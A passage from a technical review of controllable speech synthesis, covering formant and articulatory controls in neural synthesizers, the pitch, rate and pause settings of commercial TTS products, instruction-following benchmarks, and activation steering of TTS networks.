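When Ding and Xu removed the extra resonators, the F2 error also rose, to 43.9 hertz, because the three formant resonators then had to account for the rest of the spectrum as well. Removing the formant loss caused labeling errors mainly in running speech. On single Mandarin syllables, which are mostly steady vowels, it raised the F2 error only from 43.6 to 48.3 hertz.

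A neural synthesizer can also be given formants without formant labels. Meka and colleagues trained a source-filter model on 4,620 recorded sentences without any formant measurements, and restricted the filter to keep each resonator in its role. The formula for each formant places it above the previous one and below a fixed ceiling, which is 1,500 hertz for F1 and 3,000 for F2. Two extra resonators can take any frequency, but their bandwidths must exceed 1,000 hertz, so they are too broad to be mistaken for formants.

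On vowels in sentences from speakers outside the training data, this model's estimates differed from hand-corrected values by an average of 53 hertz for F1, 59 for F2 and 88 for F3. They were more accurate than estimates from Praat and several networks trained with formant labels. The model is so far a tool for measuring speech, because it needs some timing information (the phase) from the original recording to rebuild the waveform. It also relies on phonetic knowledge, which its designers supplied as limits on the filter instead of labels on the recordings.

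### How strong is the evidence?

Only ten people took the ARIS listening test, all phonetics or linguistics students and native speakers of Mandarin or Cantonese. Ding and Xu suggest that the English scores may be lower because none of the listeners was a native English speaker. That can't be the whole explanation, because ARIS scored 25 points lower in English than in Mandarin, while WORLD scored only five points lower. ARIS probably also has more trouble with English. Ding and Xu say it is less good at consonants such as "n" and "l", and English has more consonant clusters than Mandarin.

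The accuracy figures have a different weakness, which is that Praat both supplied the formant targets for training and measured the formants in the test. If Praat tends to place a speaker's F2 too high, ARIS will learn to do the same, and the test won't reveal it. Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues raised this problem about their own results.

In Meka and colleagues' tests on English vowels, Praat's measurements differed from the hand-corrected values by an average of 60 hertz for F1, 67 for F2 and 105 for F3. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those for ARIS, because the speakers and the way of calculating the error were different. But they are large enough that an F2 within 38 hertz of Praat's reading may be further than that from the true value.

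This affects the size of the errors more than the ranking. HiFi-Glot also learned from Praat's measurements, and KlattGrid is part of Praat. With ARIS, a user can also confirm from the F2 resonator's coefficients that it is at exactly 1,700 hertz, within the range the program allows. It is still uncertain whether that resonator produces the peak a listener would hear as the second formant. Testing the edited speech with an independent formant tracker, or correcting some of the measurements by hand, would help settle this.

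The comparison also slightly favors ARIS. Ding and Xu ran KlattGrid with Praat's default analysis and without noise sources, so it could not properly produce an "s". Its score of 7 out of 100 shows how badly an automatic conversion can go, but is little evidence of what a patient user could achieve. Klatt matched his copies to the recording by hand and thought them almost indistinguishable from it. HiFi-Glot may also have been at a disadvantage, since Ding and Xu say an hour of speech and 10,000 training steps were possibly too little to adapt it to a new speaker.

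The neural systems come with formant measurements, but none of the four teams reports asking listeners which vowel or word they heard in the edited speech. Lei and colleagues did ask listeners this for their HMM synthesizer in 2011, but didn't measure the formants. Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues propose repeating the classic experiments on categorical perception in future work. Phoneticians will probably want to see those experiments repeated before they trust a neural voice in place of Praat.

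All four systems also start from a recording. A user can change a vowel in a recorded sentence but can't type a new sentence and choose its F2. An experimenter could perhaps train ARIS on an hour of speech from a text-to-speech system, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Using the tongue and lips as controls

Other researchers have gone back to modeling the movements that produce the formants. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SPARC, which represents speech with 14 numbers, 50 times a second. These give the positions of six points on the lips, lower front teeth and tongue, together with pitch and loudness. Another 64 numbers, which have no individual meaning, describe the speaker's voice.

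SPARC estimates these positions from sound, so its users need no sensors. It uses a linear formula to convert the internal numbers of WavLM, a network trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech, into sensor positions. The formula was fitted to 75 minutes of sensor data from one person. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.88 with the real positions for that person, and of about 0.75 for other speakers after an adjustment for differences in anatomy. A version of HiFi-GAN, trained on 555 hours of audiobooks, turns the 14 numbers and the 64 for the speaker back into sound.

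The copies lost little. On audiobook recordings from new speakers, a speech recognizer got 5.4% of the words wrong in the copies and 4.2% in the originals. The copies had a mean opinion score of 3.82, compared with 4.01 for the originals.

In one demonstration, Cho and colleagues gradually mixed the tongue movements of "lock" with those of "rock". A speech recognizer switched from one word to the other when the mixture was about 20% "lock". In another, they shifted the loudness curve of a recording of "bay" relative to the opening of the lips. The word became "may" when the curve was 60 milliseconds early and "pay" when it was 60 milliseconds late.

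The change to "pay" makes phonetic sense because it delays the start of voicing. The change to "may" is more surprising, because "m" is a nasal sound and SPARC, like Ling and colleagues' tongue-controlled system, has no control for the soft palate. The vocoder has presumably learned that a loud voice behind closed lips usually means an "m". This lets users produce an "m", but someone who only wanted more voicing before a "b" might get one by accident. The 14 numbers have clear physical meanings, but a trained network still determines how they affect the sound, as in Wavebender GAN.

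*ARTI-6* (Lee, Foley and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing part of the anatomy. Its six controls, derived from real-time MRI scans, include one each for the soft palate, the root of the tongue and the larynx. Estimates of these controls from sound correlated with the measured values at 0.87. The goal of *Teaching Machines to Speak Using Articulatory Control* (2025) is a system in which a person can explain every step from movement to sound, but the paper reports that the system's speech doesn't yet match that of ordinary neural synthesizers.

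A more recent system also takes text as input. In *Articulatory Source-Filter TTS*, Bandekar, Watanabe and Ghosh (2026) first trained a network on 36 hours of sensor data from 86 speakers to estimate tongue, lip and jaw positions from sound. They applied it to a large collection of audiobooks and used the estimates to train a text-to-speech system. Given a sentence, the system predicts the movements, pitch and energy. One network turns the pitch and energy into a spectrogram of the source, and another turns the movements into a spectrogram of the filter. The system refines the source spectrogram, adds it to the filter spectrogram on a logarithmic scale and sends the result to a neural vocoder.

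The controls made the speech slightly less faithful to the recordings. A standard measure of spectral error was 5.89 with the controls and 5.73 for the same system without them. The movements the system predicted from text correlated with real sensor data at 0.67 to 0.69. Some inaccuracy is inevitable, because a text doesn't determine exactly how a person will move their tongue.

As a demonstration, Bandekar and colleagues changed an accent by removing the "r" that most Americans pronounce in words like "car" and many English people drop. They flattened the movements of the tongue tip and tongue body during the "r", which also shifted F3, the formant most closely associated with that sound.

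Bandekar and colleagues believe theirs is the first text-to-speech system to offer physical control of this kind. That may be true of neural systems, but in 2008 Ling and colleagues' HMM synthesizer already let users move the tongue. The new system may also share a problem with the older one. The network that produces the filter spectrogram receives both the tongue movements and information derived from the text. When a user flattens the tongue to remove an "r", the text information still indicates an "r". This kind of conflict weakened tongue control in Ling and colleagues' system.

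## What can users of current text-to-speech systems set?

Users of many text-to-speech voices from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and ElevenLabs can set the pitch, speaking rate, pauses and pronunciation, but these companies document no F2 setting for their voices. Some of the newest voices accept fewer of these settings than older ones from the same company. Users can instead write instructions in ordinary words, such as "whisper, slowly". Anyone can do this, but systems follow these instructions less precisely than numerical settings.

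### Pitch, energy and duration as inputs

Some neural systems have numerical settings built into their design. FastSpeech had already brought back an explicit duration for every speech sound. *FastSpeech 2* (2020) adds pitch and energy, which is the magnitude of each frame of the mel spectrogram and mainly affects loudness. To read a sentence aloud, the system does the following:

1. An encoder turns each phonetic symbol into a list of numbers.
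2. A duration predictor estimates how many frames the sound should last, and the program repeats the symbol's list that many times.
3. Two more predictors estimate the pitch and energy of every frame.
4. The program converts these values into lists of the same length and adds them to the symbol's list.
5. A decoder turns the result into a mel spectrogram, and a vocoder turns that into sound.

During training, the decoder receives the durations, pitch and energy measured in the recording, while the predictors learn to estimate the same values from the text. During synthesis, the decoder receives the predicted values instead, and a user can change them before it does. If the system predicts eight frames of 12.5 milliseconds and an F0 of 190 hertz for the vowel in "bet", a user can lengthen the vowel from 100 to 150 milliseconds by changing the eight frames to 12. Changing the F0 to 220 hertz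 should raise the vowel's pitch.

FastPitch, a similar system, uses one average pitch value per speech sound. *JETS* (2022) averages both pitch and energy this way. *Varianceflow* (2023) explains that averaging makes pitch easier to predict from the text. Averaging also makes pitch easier to edit, since "bet" has three pitch values instead of one for every frame. But a user can't specify a pitch that falls and then rises within one vowel, as in one of the Mandarin tones, so the decoder has to supply that movement.

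These settings pass the test of meaning because they stand for measurable quantities. Duration is also accurate, since the decoder produces exactly as many frames as the program gives it. Pitch is less certain, because no formula forces the decoder to follow the supplied value. Training pushes it to do so, since the text alone didn't determine the pitch of the recordings, but the decoder may do badly with values far outside the speaker's range, as Wavebender GAN did at first.

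The controls may also not be independent. Editing the pitch value leaves the duration unchanged, but raising it could make the voice sound tenser, because the decoder may have learned that this speaker's voice becomes tenser at high pitches. The controls also cover too little, since the decoder determines the formants and breathiness. An engineer can trace a wrong stress or a rushed word to a predicted value and correct it, but if a vowel sounds bad despite having the right symbol, pitch and length, the cause is somewhere in the decoder or vocoder.

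### Setting the length of token-based speech

Language models that predict audio tokens normally determine the timing as they generate speech, but several recent ones let the user set the total length in advance. *VoiceStar* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model represents positions in the text and speech so that it can track its progress towards a target duration. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) adopts this method and adds a program that estimates a length from the number of speech sounds when the user doesn't set one.

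*IndexTTS2* (2025) reports that its model missed the requested number of tokens by between 0.014% and 0.067%, or at most about one token in 1,500, on Chinese sentences at five lengths from 0.75 to 1.25 times the original. Changing the length also had little effect on the word error rate.

That is accurate enough to fit a translated line into a film scene, but the user sets only the total duration. The model divides that time among the sounds, and it might shorten a sentence mostly by cutting its pauses. An experimenter who wants the vowel in "bed" to last 211 milliseconds still needs a system like FastSpeech 2.

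*VoXtream2* (2026) lets users set a speaking rate in syllables per second and change it while the model is speaking. The model can speak as slowly as one syllable per second, though it makes many more word errors at slow rates. Its highest reliable rate is about five or six, which is normal for human speech but far too slow for many practised screen-reader users. The paper measures the rate over three-second windows, so its results don't show how accurately a user could time a single syllable.

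### Settings in commercial voices

Most commercial systems accept Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), a standard set of tags that users put around or between words. For example, users can request a three-second pause with `<break time="3s"/>`. The prosody tag sets pitch, rate and volume, and the phoneme tag gives a pronunciation in phonetic symbols.

The table is based on the companies' documentation from 2026, except where a row gives an earlier date. "Approximate" means users can ask for a pause but can't set its length.

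| Voices | Pitch | Rate | Pauses | Phonetic spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon neural and long-form | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon generative | No | Whole sentences only | Yes | Partly |
| Microsoft voices before HD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft DragonHD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Dragon HD Omni | No | No | No | No |
| Google Standard and WaveNet, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In beta |
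| Google Studio, 2023 | Not in SSML | Not in SSML | Yes | Yes |
| Google Chirp 3, April 2025 | No | Separate setting | Approximate | No |
| Google Chirp 3, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Gemini 3.8 | In words | In words | Approximate | None documented |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2 | None documented | 0.7 to 1.2 times normal | Up to 3 seconds | Yes |
| ElevenLabs v3 | None documented | 0.7 to 1.2 times normal | Approximate | No tag |
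| ElevenLabs v4 | None documented | 0.7 to 1.2 times normal | Approximate | Between slashes |

Amazon's newer voices all lack a pitch setting, according to AWS's *Controlling volume, speaking rate, and pitch*. A screen reader that raises the pitch for capital letters could therefore do so only with a standard voice. AWS's *Supported SSML tags* lists several other tags that only standard voices accept, including those for emphasis, whispering, soft speech and maximum duration. Another, vocal-tract-length, was probably the closest thing to a formant setting in any of these products.

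Microsoft has removed the most controls. Its voices before HD accept the full set of tags, but Microsoft's *high definition voices* says that neither of its two main HD models accepts the prosody tag. The newer model, Dragon HD Omni, also ignores the tags for pauses and phonetic spelling. Raising its cfg_scale parameter, which runs from 1.0 to 2.0, makes the speech faster but also makes the delivery depend more strongly on the context, so a user can't change the speed alone.

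*Introducing Dragon HD Omni* (GarfieldHe, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, presents this as a convenience, listing "heavy SSML tuning effort" among the problems that the model removes for developers. That is probably fair for someone producing a podcast, since writing tags takes time and people often used them to repair unnatural prosody that newer voices don't have.

Google dropped settings too but has since restored many of them. Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes* record that its Studio voices gained support for SSML in June 2023, except for the prosody and emphasis tags. In April 2025, Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* stated that the new Chirp voices did not support SSML and that their controls for pace and pauses could be inconsistent. Google added custom pronunciations in May 2025 and the first SSML tags in October. By September 2026, the updated version of *Chirp 3* also listed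 the tags for prosody and timed pauses. The tags don't work when a program streams the speech as it is generated, but the separate pace setting does.

Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* tells users of the Gemini voices to ask for pitch and pace in words, for example "high pitch, cheerful and excited inflection". A user can insert a short or a long pause, but can't specify a length such as 1.5 seconds.

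ElevenLabs has both added and removed settings. It added a speed setting for programmers in February 2025, but its *Best practices* says that the v3 and v4 models no longer accept timed pauses. v4 again accepts phonetic spelling, written in the International Phonetic Alphabet between slashes. The results can still vary with the voice and the phrase, so the company suggests generating the speech several times and choosing the best version.

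The history of Chirp 3 suggests that companies can add these settings to a modern neural voice if enough customers want them. Google doesn't explain how it added them. A program may change the pitch and speed of the finished sound, much as Praat does with recordings, in which case Google need not have changed the network.

Documentation also lists the settings a product accepts but rarely specifies how closely the speech follows them. Amazon explains that the effects depend on the voice and that "no absolute value is available", so a user can request a 10% higher pitch for a standard voice but not a pitch of 200 hertz.

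### How systems learn to follow instructions

A system that follows written instructions has to learn from recordings with descriptions attached. Few recordings come with one, so developers usually produce them automatically:

1. Programs measure the pitch, speed and loudness of each recording, and may also estimate the speaker's gender or emotion.
2. They sort each measurement into bands, such as low, normal and high.
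3. A language model turns the labels into a sentence.
4. The speech model learns to predict the recording from its words and its description.

A user writes a description of the speech they want, similar to this example from *Unlocking Fine-Grained and Within-Utterance Speaking Style Control in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026): "A male voice speaks slowly at a normal pitch and a clean quality".

The second step removes most of the precision. If the "high" band for women starts at 220 hertz, recordings at 225 and 280 hertz get the same label. The model may learn that "high" means somewhere in that range, but not how many hertz separate "high" from "slightly high".

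Some developers then train the model further to follow instructions better. *Listen, Critique, and Refine* (2026) describes a system that does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. Five senior speech researchers compared its speech with the original model's on 120 instructions, without knowing which was which. They rated the best version 24.4% higher for following the instructions and 9.2% higher for naturalness, though five specialists may judge speech differently from customers.

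### Who judges whether a voice sounds weary?

Those researchers took their test instructions from a public benchmark, *InstructTTSEval*, which measures how well systems follow complex instructions. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2025) introduced it and found "substantial room for further improvement". The benchmark has 6,000 test cases in two languages, drawn from films, television dramas and variety shows. In the first of its three tasks, the instructions specify acoustic details. In the second, they describe the delivery more loosely and leave some details out, and in the third, they give the system a role to play. Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, judges whether the speech fits the instruction.

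An AI judge makes it practical to rate 6,000 cases, but its ratings need checking against people's. It may also favour speech from related models, and the benchmark includes Google's own Gemini-TTS-Pro. The scores are also hard to compare because, as *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026) points out, Gemini-TTS-Pro and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts can only change the delivery of a fixed voice, while other systems create a new voice from the description. A low score could therefore mean that the product doesn't allow the requested voice.

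Other benchmarks add different checks. *MINT-Bench* (2026) checks, in order, whether the system said the right words, whether it followed the instruction, and how good the speech sounded. *StyleBench* (2026) keeps the words of a reply the same while the user asks for more or less speed, volume or pitch, so the words can't account for any difference. *OV-InstructTTS* (2026) uses human ratings from 1 to 5 alongside scores from Gemini.

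A program can measure the result for simple properties such as pitch and volume. *HiStyle* (2025) reports that the requested pitch level matched an automatic label in 92.87% of cases, and the requested volume in 95.56%. These figures are high partly because the labels are broad, so a voice anywhere in the "high" band counts as correct.

Listeners don't always agree on how well speech matches an instruction. In *DialInstruct-TTS* (2026), listeners rated several systems on this, and the ratings had a variance of 0.90 for the paper's own system, 1.32 for CosyVoice3, 1.42 for Qwen3-TTS and 1.80 for Irodori-TTS. The paper attributes high variance to disagreement among listeners, but it could also mean that a system followed some instructions well and others badly. For the paper's own system, the variance was 0.32 for "happy" and 1.57 for "sad". Sad speech can be quiet and flat or close to tears,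 so listeners may have expected different things.

### "Slightly", "very" and "extremely"

In *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested whether five text-to-speech systems respond in proportion to words of degree. They gave the systems requests such as "Speak in a Very High tone", then measured pitch, loudness and speaking rate. For emotions, American listeners rated the intensity from 1 to 5.

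Only gpt-4o-mini-tts reliably put "slightly", "very" and "extremely" in the right order on all four. The two versions of Parler-TTS and the other two systems produced small or irregular differences, and listeners sometimes heard a stronger request as a weaker emotion. The test covered only five systems from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Steps in the right order can still be very uneven. *FlexiVoice* (2026) asked for low, normal and high pitch and reports how well the request correlated with the measured F0:

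| System | Pitch, English | Pitch, Chinese | Speed, English | Speed, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiVoice | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Parler-TTS | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| VoxInstruct | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| PromptStyle | 0.24 | – | 0.05 | – |
| PromptTTS | 0.12 | – | 0.24 | – |

A correlation as high as 0.91 is possible even when the steps differ greatly in size. If the three requests produced 150, 160 and 230 hertz, the correlation would be 0.92, although the second step would be seven times as large as the first.

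Words themselves are unevenly spaced in intensity. Lin and colleagues also tested adjectives for happiness, using intensities from a dictionary in which people had rated words on a scale from 0 to 1. "Satisfied" has an intensity of 0.50, "content" 0.69, "happy" 0.79, "overjoyed" 0.91 and "ecstatic" 0.95. Even a system that reproduced these values perfectly would raise the intensity by 0.19 from "satisfied" to "content" but by less than 0.05 from "overjoyed" to "ecstatic".

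*Unlocking Fine-Grained and Within-Utterance Speaking Style Control in Text-to-Speech Models* describes a way to choose settings that fall between words. The method takes two descriptions that differ in one word, such as "high" and "low", and finds the difference between them in the model's internal numbers. A user can then move part of the way from one to the other, but halfway in those numbers isn't necessarily halfway between the two pitches in hertz.

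Requests to emphasize a particular word worked poorly. When Lin and colleagues tested this, listeners picked the requested word only 26.5% of the time with the best system, again gpt-4o-mini-tts, compared with about 14% for guessing. The task was also hard for the listeners, who chose correctly in only 41% of the recordings used to check them, so even a perfect system might not score much above 41%.

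Age was also hard to control. Listeners judged gpt-4o-mini-tts's attempts at an elderly voice 180 times, answering "adult" 163 times and "elderly" five times. This is partly because the user is asking a fixed adult voice to sound old. Google tells users of its Gemini voices not to ask for a different age, and to choose or design another voice instead.

### Asking for the same thing twice

Klatt's synthesizer can repeat a sentence exactly, but many newer products are designed to vary their speech. Microsoft says its HD voices vary slightly with each output because human voices naturally vary. Users can reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

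The variation matters most when it is larger than the effect of the instruction. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, measured both for CosyVoice3, VoxCPM2 and Fish-Speech-S2. Each system read ten English texts in each of six speakers' voices, three times with different random numbers. It did this without a style instruction and again with each instruction, such as a request for a "deep" or "bright" voice, which gave 180 pairs of recordings per system and instruction.

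For "deep", they looked for a lower F0 and a lower roll-off, the frequency below which 85% of the sound energy lies. For "bright", they looked for a higher roll-off and a higher spectral centroid. The table shows how often the speech changed in the expected direction, and how often the change exceeded the ordinary variation between readings:

| System | Request | Expected direction | Clear change |
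|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice3 | Deep | 84.4% | 32 of 180 |
| | Bright | 71.1% | 99 of 180 |
| VoxCPM2 | Deep | 77.2% | 24 of 180 |
| | Bright | 47.8% | 55 of 180 |
| Fish-Speech-S2 | Deep | 71.1% | 2 of 180 |
| | Bright | 48.9% | 55 of 180 |

These systems usually made the voice deeper when asked, but rarely by more than it might have changed without the request. With VoxCPM2 and Fish-Speech-S2, asking for brightness was no more likely to move the speech in the expected direction than in the opposite one. "Bright" is a vague word, and these measurements may miss part of what people mean by it.

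A direct request for a lower pitch also had a small effect, lowering the average F0 by 7.3 hertz in CosyVoice3, 7.2 in VoxCPM2 and 4.8 in Fish-Speech-S2. For a man with an F0 of 125 hertz, 7.3 hertz is about one semitone, the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano. Listeners could probably hear that in a direct comparison, but someone who asked for a lower voice may have wanted a larger change.

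Models can also follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation goes on, though the evidence for pitch is mixed. *Style Amnesia* (2025) asked spoken chat models to keep a high or low pitch over four turns. When asked for a high pitch, GPT-4o spoke higher than its normal voice 89.0% of the time in the first turn and 75.6% in the fourth. Its success with low pitch rose slightly, from 81.0% to 83.3%.

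### What else changes with a deep voice

Zhou and Wu also checked whether other properties stayed the same when a reading clearly changed as requested. With CosyVoice3, at least one other property changed by a large amount in 93.8% of the clearly deeper readings and 89.9% of the clearly brighter ones. The lowest rate was 54.5%, for bright voices in Fish-Speech-S2. The words and the speaker's identity mostly stayed the same, but a deeper voice might also be quieter or speak at a different speed.

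These rates probably overstate the crosstalk. Each request had six "unrequested" measurements, so there were six chances to find a change, and some of the six are closely related to the requested ones. For "deep", a lower roll-off counted as requested but a lower spectral centroid counted as unrequested, even though both fall when a voice loses high frequencies. Duration and speaking rate also counted as separate measurements. A nonsense instruction also shifted several measurements in some systems, which suggests that adding any instruction can disturb the voice.

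Even so, the systems are a poor choice for changing one property and keeping the rest. Zhou and Wu counted a request as a success only if the voice changed clearly, the words and speaker stayed the same, and the other properties hardly moved. Single attempts succeeded about 4.8% of the time, and choosing one of three generated versions raised this to about 14%. Several ways of choosing did about equally well, so most of the improvement came from having more versions. But picking the version with the fewest side effects did reduce unrequested changes, from 0.344 to 0.276 on the paper's scale, and listeners noticed the improvement.

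Users can't always prevent side effects by asking. Google warns that instructions such as "do not switch speaker identity" make the voice of its Gemini models more likely to drift, and recommends leaving them out. ElevenLabs warns that v4 can produce a sound effect in response to a tag meant to set the style of speaking, because it generates both speech and sound effects. A user who gets the wrong result can reword the request and try again, but has no list of settings to check for the mistake.

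### What a written instruction can do

Despite these problems, written instructions suit most users better than numbers do. A teacher can ask for a story to sound spooky without knowing what spectral tilt is. Lin and colleagues argue that written instructions could make speech synthesis more accessible in education, assistive technology, and audio and video production.

Words can also describe qualities that involve many acoustic properties at once. To make Klatt's synthesizer whisper, a user has to replace the voicing in every voiced sound with breath noise of the right strength. A "sarcastic" voice may need changes to pitch, timing and emphasis that depend on the sentence. Unrequested changes are less of a problem here, because a person who asks for sarcasm wants whatever changes make the speech sound sarcastic.

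Microsoft's list of styles for its HD voices includes "doubtful", which people who speak through a device might want. But Microsoft says that the effect of a style depends strongly on the meaning of the text. The word "yes" provides little context, so a user would need to test a doubtful "yes" before relying on it in conversation.

A system can combine written descriptions with numerical controls. In *Controllable Speaking Styles Using a Large Language Model* (2023), a language model takes the text and a description of the situation and outputs changes to the F0, energy and duration of each word. A system based on FastSpeech 2 applies these changes before generating the audio. A user could therefore ask for a doubtful "yes", check the model's changes to pitch and duration, and correct them. The method can change only these three properties, so it couldn't produce a whisper.

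## Can a trained neural synthesizer be read from the inside?

A neural synthesizer has no list of settings that a user could check to see why asking for a deeper voice also changed the speed. But researchers with a copy of the model can record and change its internal values. They have found values that vary with pitch, formants, speaking rate and emotion, and have altered the speech by changing them. They have also corrected individual mispronounced words, but they can rarely say why a particular error happened.

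All of this work starts from a finished model and requires its weights, so outsiders can't do it with most commercial voices.

### What a probe can prove

For every slice of speech, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers. In CosyVoice3, the list has 896. A probe reads a property of the speech from such a list. A simple one for F0 is

F0 ≈ b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₈₉₆h₈₉₆

where the h values are the layer's numbers. Researchers measure F0 in some recordings, choose the weights w and the constant b that predict it best, and test the probe on other recordings. They can do the same for F2. To identify speakers, they use a version that gives a probability for each speaker.

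If a probe can predict F0 on new recordings, the layer contains information about F0, but the rest of the network may not use it. Testing whether it does requires changing the layer's activations and measuring how the speech changes.

Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, read and changed speaking rate from the internal activity of Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and CosyVoice2. A probe could distinguish slow speech from fast speech almost perfectly at nearly every layer. But changing the activity altered the speed only around the middle of each network, with almost no effect in the early layers and a fading effect towards the output. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy could therefore easily have led to one where the control didn't work.

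Changing a network's activity along a probe's direction can also alter properties other than the one the probe measures. Suppose one internal number equals pitch plus loudness and another equals loudness alone. A probe can recover the pitch perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first. But moving the activity in the probe's direction raises the first number and lowers the second, which also makes the speech quieter. If researchers instead compare high-pitched and low-pitched recordings of equal loudness, only the first number differs on average, and changing it alone changes only the pitch.

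Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, compared these two methods in CSM and Fish Audio S2, which both generate audio tokens. They studied the pitch at the end of sentences such as "They honored Melanie", which rises if the sentence ends with a question mark. Their probe distinguished questions from statements well, but pushing the models' activity along the probe's direction moved the pitch only 5% of the way from one to the other in CSM and 14% in S2. Pushing it along the difference between the average activity for questions and for statements moved the pitch about 75% of the way in both models.

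They also traced how intonation passes through these systems. A large network chooses the first audio token for each slice of speech, and a smaller network adds the rest, 31 in CSM and nine in S2. When the smaller network received the large network's internal state from the question while producing the statement, the pitch moved 98% of the way towards the question in CSM and 91% in S2. Giving it the question's first tokens instead moved the pitch only 1% of the way in CSM and 11% in S2. Because these swaps are interventions, they show that the smaller network gets intonation mainly from the large network's internal state.

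### Finding F0 and the formants with 20 seconds of artificial speech

The closest anyone has come to finding Klatt's parameters inside a trained network is probably the work of Sadok, Leglaive and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and controlling the source-filter representation of speech with a variational autoencoder*. They trained a variational autoencoder on 25 hours of unlabelled speech from about 100 people. It compresses the spectrum of each 64-millisecond slice into 16 numbers. They then looked for the formants as follows:

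1. They used Soundgen, a source-filter synthesizer, to make four artificial sounds, each with only one property changing. In one, F2 rose from 800 to 2,800 hertz while F0, F1 and F3 stayed fixed.
2. They passed each sound through the encoder and recorded the 16 numbers.
3. Principal component analysis found the directions in which the numbers moved. F0 needed four directions, F1 needed one, and F2 and F3 needed three each.
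4. They fitted a curve that converts a value in hertz into a position along those directions.

The four sounds lasted about 20 seconds in total, and nobody had to label them by hand because the synthesizer's settings were the labels. To set F2 to a value y, the program computes

z′ = z − UUᵀz + U·g(y)

where z is the list of 16 numbers for a slice, measured from its average in the artificial sound, U contains the directions for F2, and g is the fitted curve. The second term removes the old F2 and the third adds the new one.

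The directions for different properties were nearly at right angles, which should keep crosstalk low. Locatello and colleagues' theorem allows this. In the example of pitch and speaking rate, turning the axes by 45 degrees spoiled both controls but left the pitch and rate directions at right angles, and a few labelled sounds would have been enough to find them. A more complicated transformation could have mixed the two directions, but training apparently didn't produce one here.

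Sadok and colleagues tested the edits on vowels from 50 men and 50 women. The table shows the average difference between each measured property and its intended value. For the three properties that the user did not edit, the intended value was the original one:

| Property edited | F0 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| F1 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| F2 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
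| F3 | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

F0 edits were very accurate, but a 6.2% error in an F2 of 1,500 hertz is 93 hertz, nearly a whole step in a series from "boot" to "beet" with 100-hertz steps. Some of the crosstalk is probably measurement error, since F1 appeared to be off by 3.7% when WORLD changed F0, even though WORLD keeps the shape of the spectrum separate from F0.

The edits also made the speech sound worse. On an automatic measure of naturalness, the original vowels scored 2.60, WORLD's F0 edits 2.49 and the autoencoder's 2.08. Sadok and colleagues mostly blame the step that turns spectra back into sound. They were not trying to outperform signal processing.

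The network in that study can't read text aloud, and it handles each slice of sound separately. No comparable study seems to have found separate directions for F1, F2 and F3 in a current text-to-speech system, so phoneticians still can't use this method to set F2 in a new sentence they type.

### Steering the speed

Studies of text-to-speech systems have mostly looked for properties broader than formants. The usual method is activation steering, which shifts the network's activations in a chosen direction while it generates speech.

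To find a direction for speed, Verdini and colleagues took 500 recordings and used signal processing to make a slower and a faster copy of each. The copies had the same words, voice and pitch, so the average difference in activity between them mainly reflected speed. They then compared two ways of using that direction:

adding: h → h + kΔv

clamping: h → h + (kΔ − s)v

Here h is the layer's activity, v is the direction, k is the user's setting, Δ is half the gap between fast and slow speech, and s is how far the activity already lies from neutral along v. Adding applies the same push at every step, even if the speech is already slow enough. Because the model continues from its own earlier output, the pushes accumulate. Clamping pushes the activity only as far as the target, so it adds nothing once the activity is there.

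The difference was dramatic when they slowed Qwen3-TTS down a lot:

| | Words per second | Word error rate | Readings that never ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 92% |
| Clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0% |

Clamping still lowered predicted naturalness from 3.39 to 2.76 out of 5 and similarity to the target speaker from 0.71 to 0.52.

Smaller changes worked better. On 1,088 new sentences, requests for 25% faster speech produced speech that was 21 to 33% faster across the three systems, and requests for 25% slower speech produced speech that was 23 to 32% slower. Word errors stayed fairly close to normal in Qwen3-TTS and MOSS-TTS. In CosyVoice2, clamping to a faster speed raised the error rate from 2.4% to 17.6%, while adding raised it only to 4.2%.

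Listeners compared clamped speech from Qwen3-TTS with ordinary speech that a program had stretched or squeezed to the same speed. They preferred the clamped version in 48.2% of 800 comparisons and the stretched one in 40.8%. That is a small gain, and stretching reaches the requested speed exactly. But clamping works while the model generates speech, so it needs no second pass over the audio.

Verdini and colleagues doubt that their method will transfer easily to pitch or emotion, because no simple program changes only pitch or only emotion. PSOLA comes fairly close for pitch, so it might be worth trying.

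### Steering emotion and intonation

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoSteer-TTS*, collected 6,900 recorded utterances in English and Chinese, each labelled as neutral or as one of six emotions. They steered F5-TTS, E2-TTS and CosyVoice2 with the average differences in internal activity between emotional and neutral utterances. F5-TTS and E2-TTS refine noise into a whole spectrogram over 32 steps, and the method shifted their activity at every step. It built the direction of the shift from the 200 positions in the speech where a shift changed the emotion most, according to an emotion classifier.

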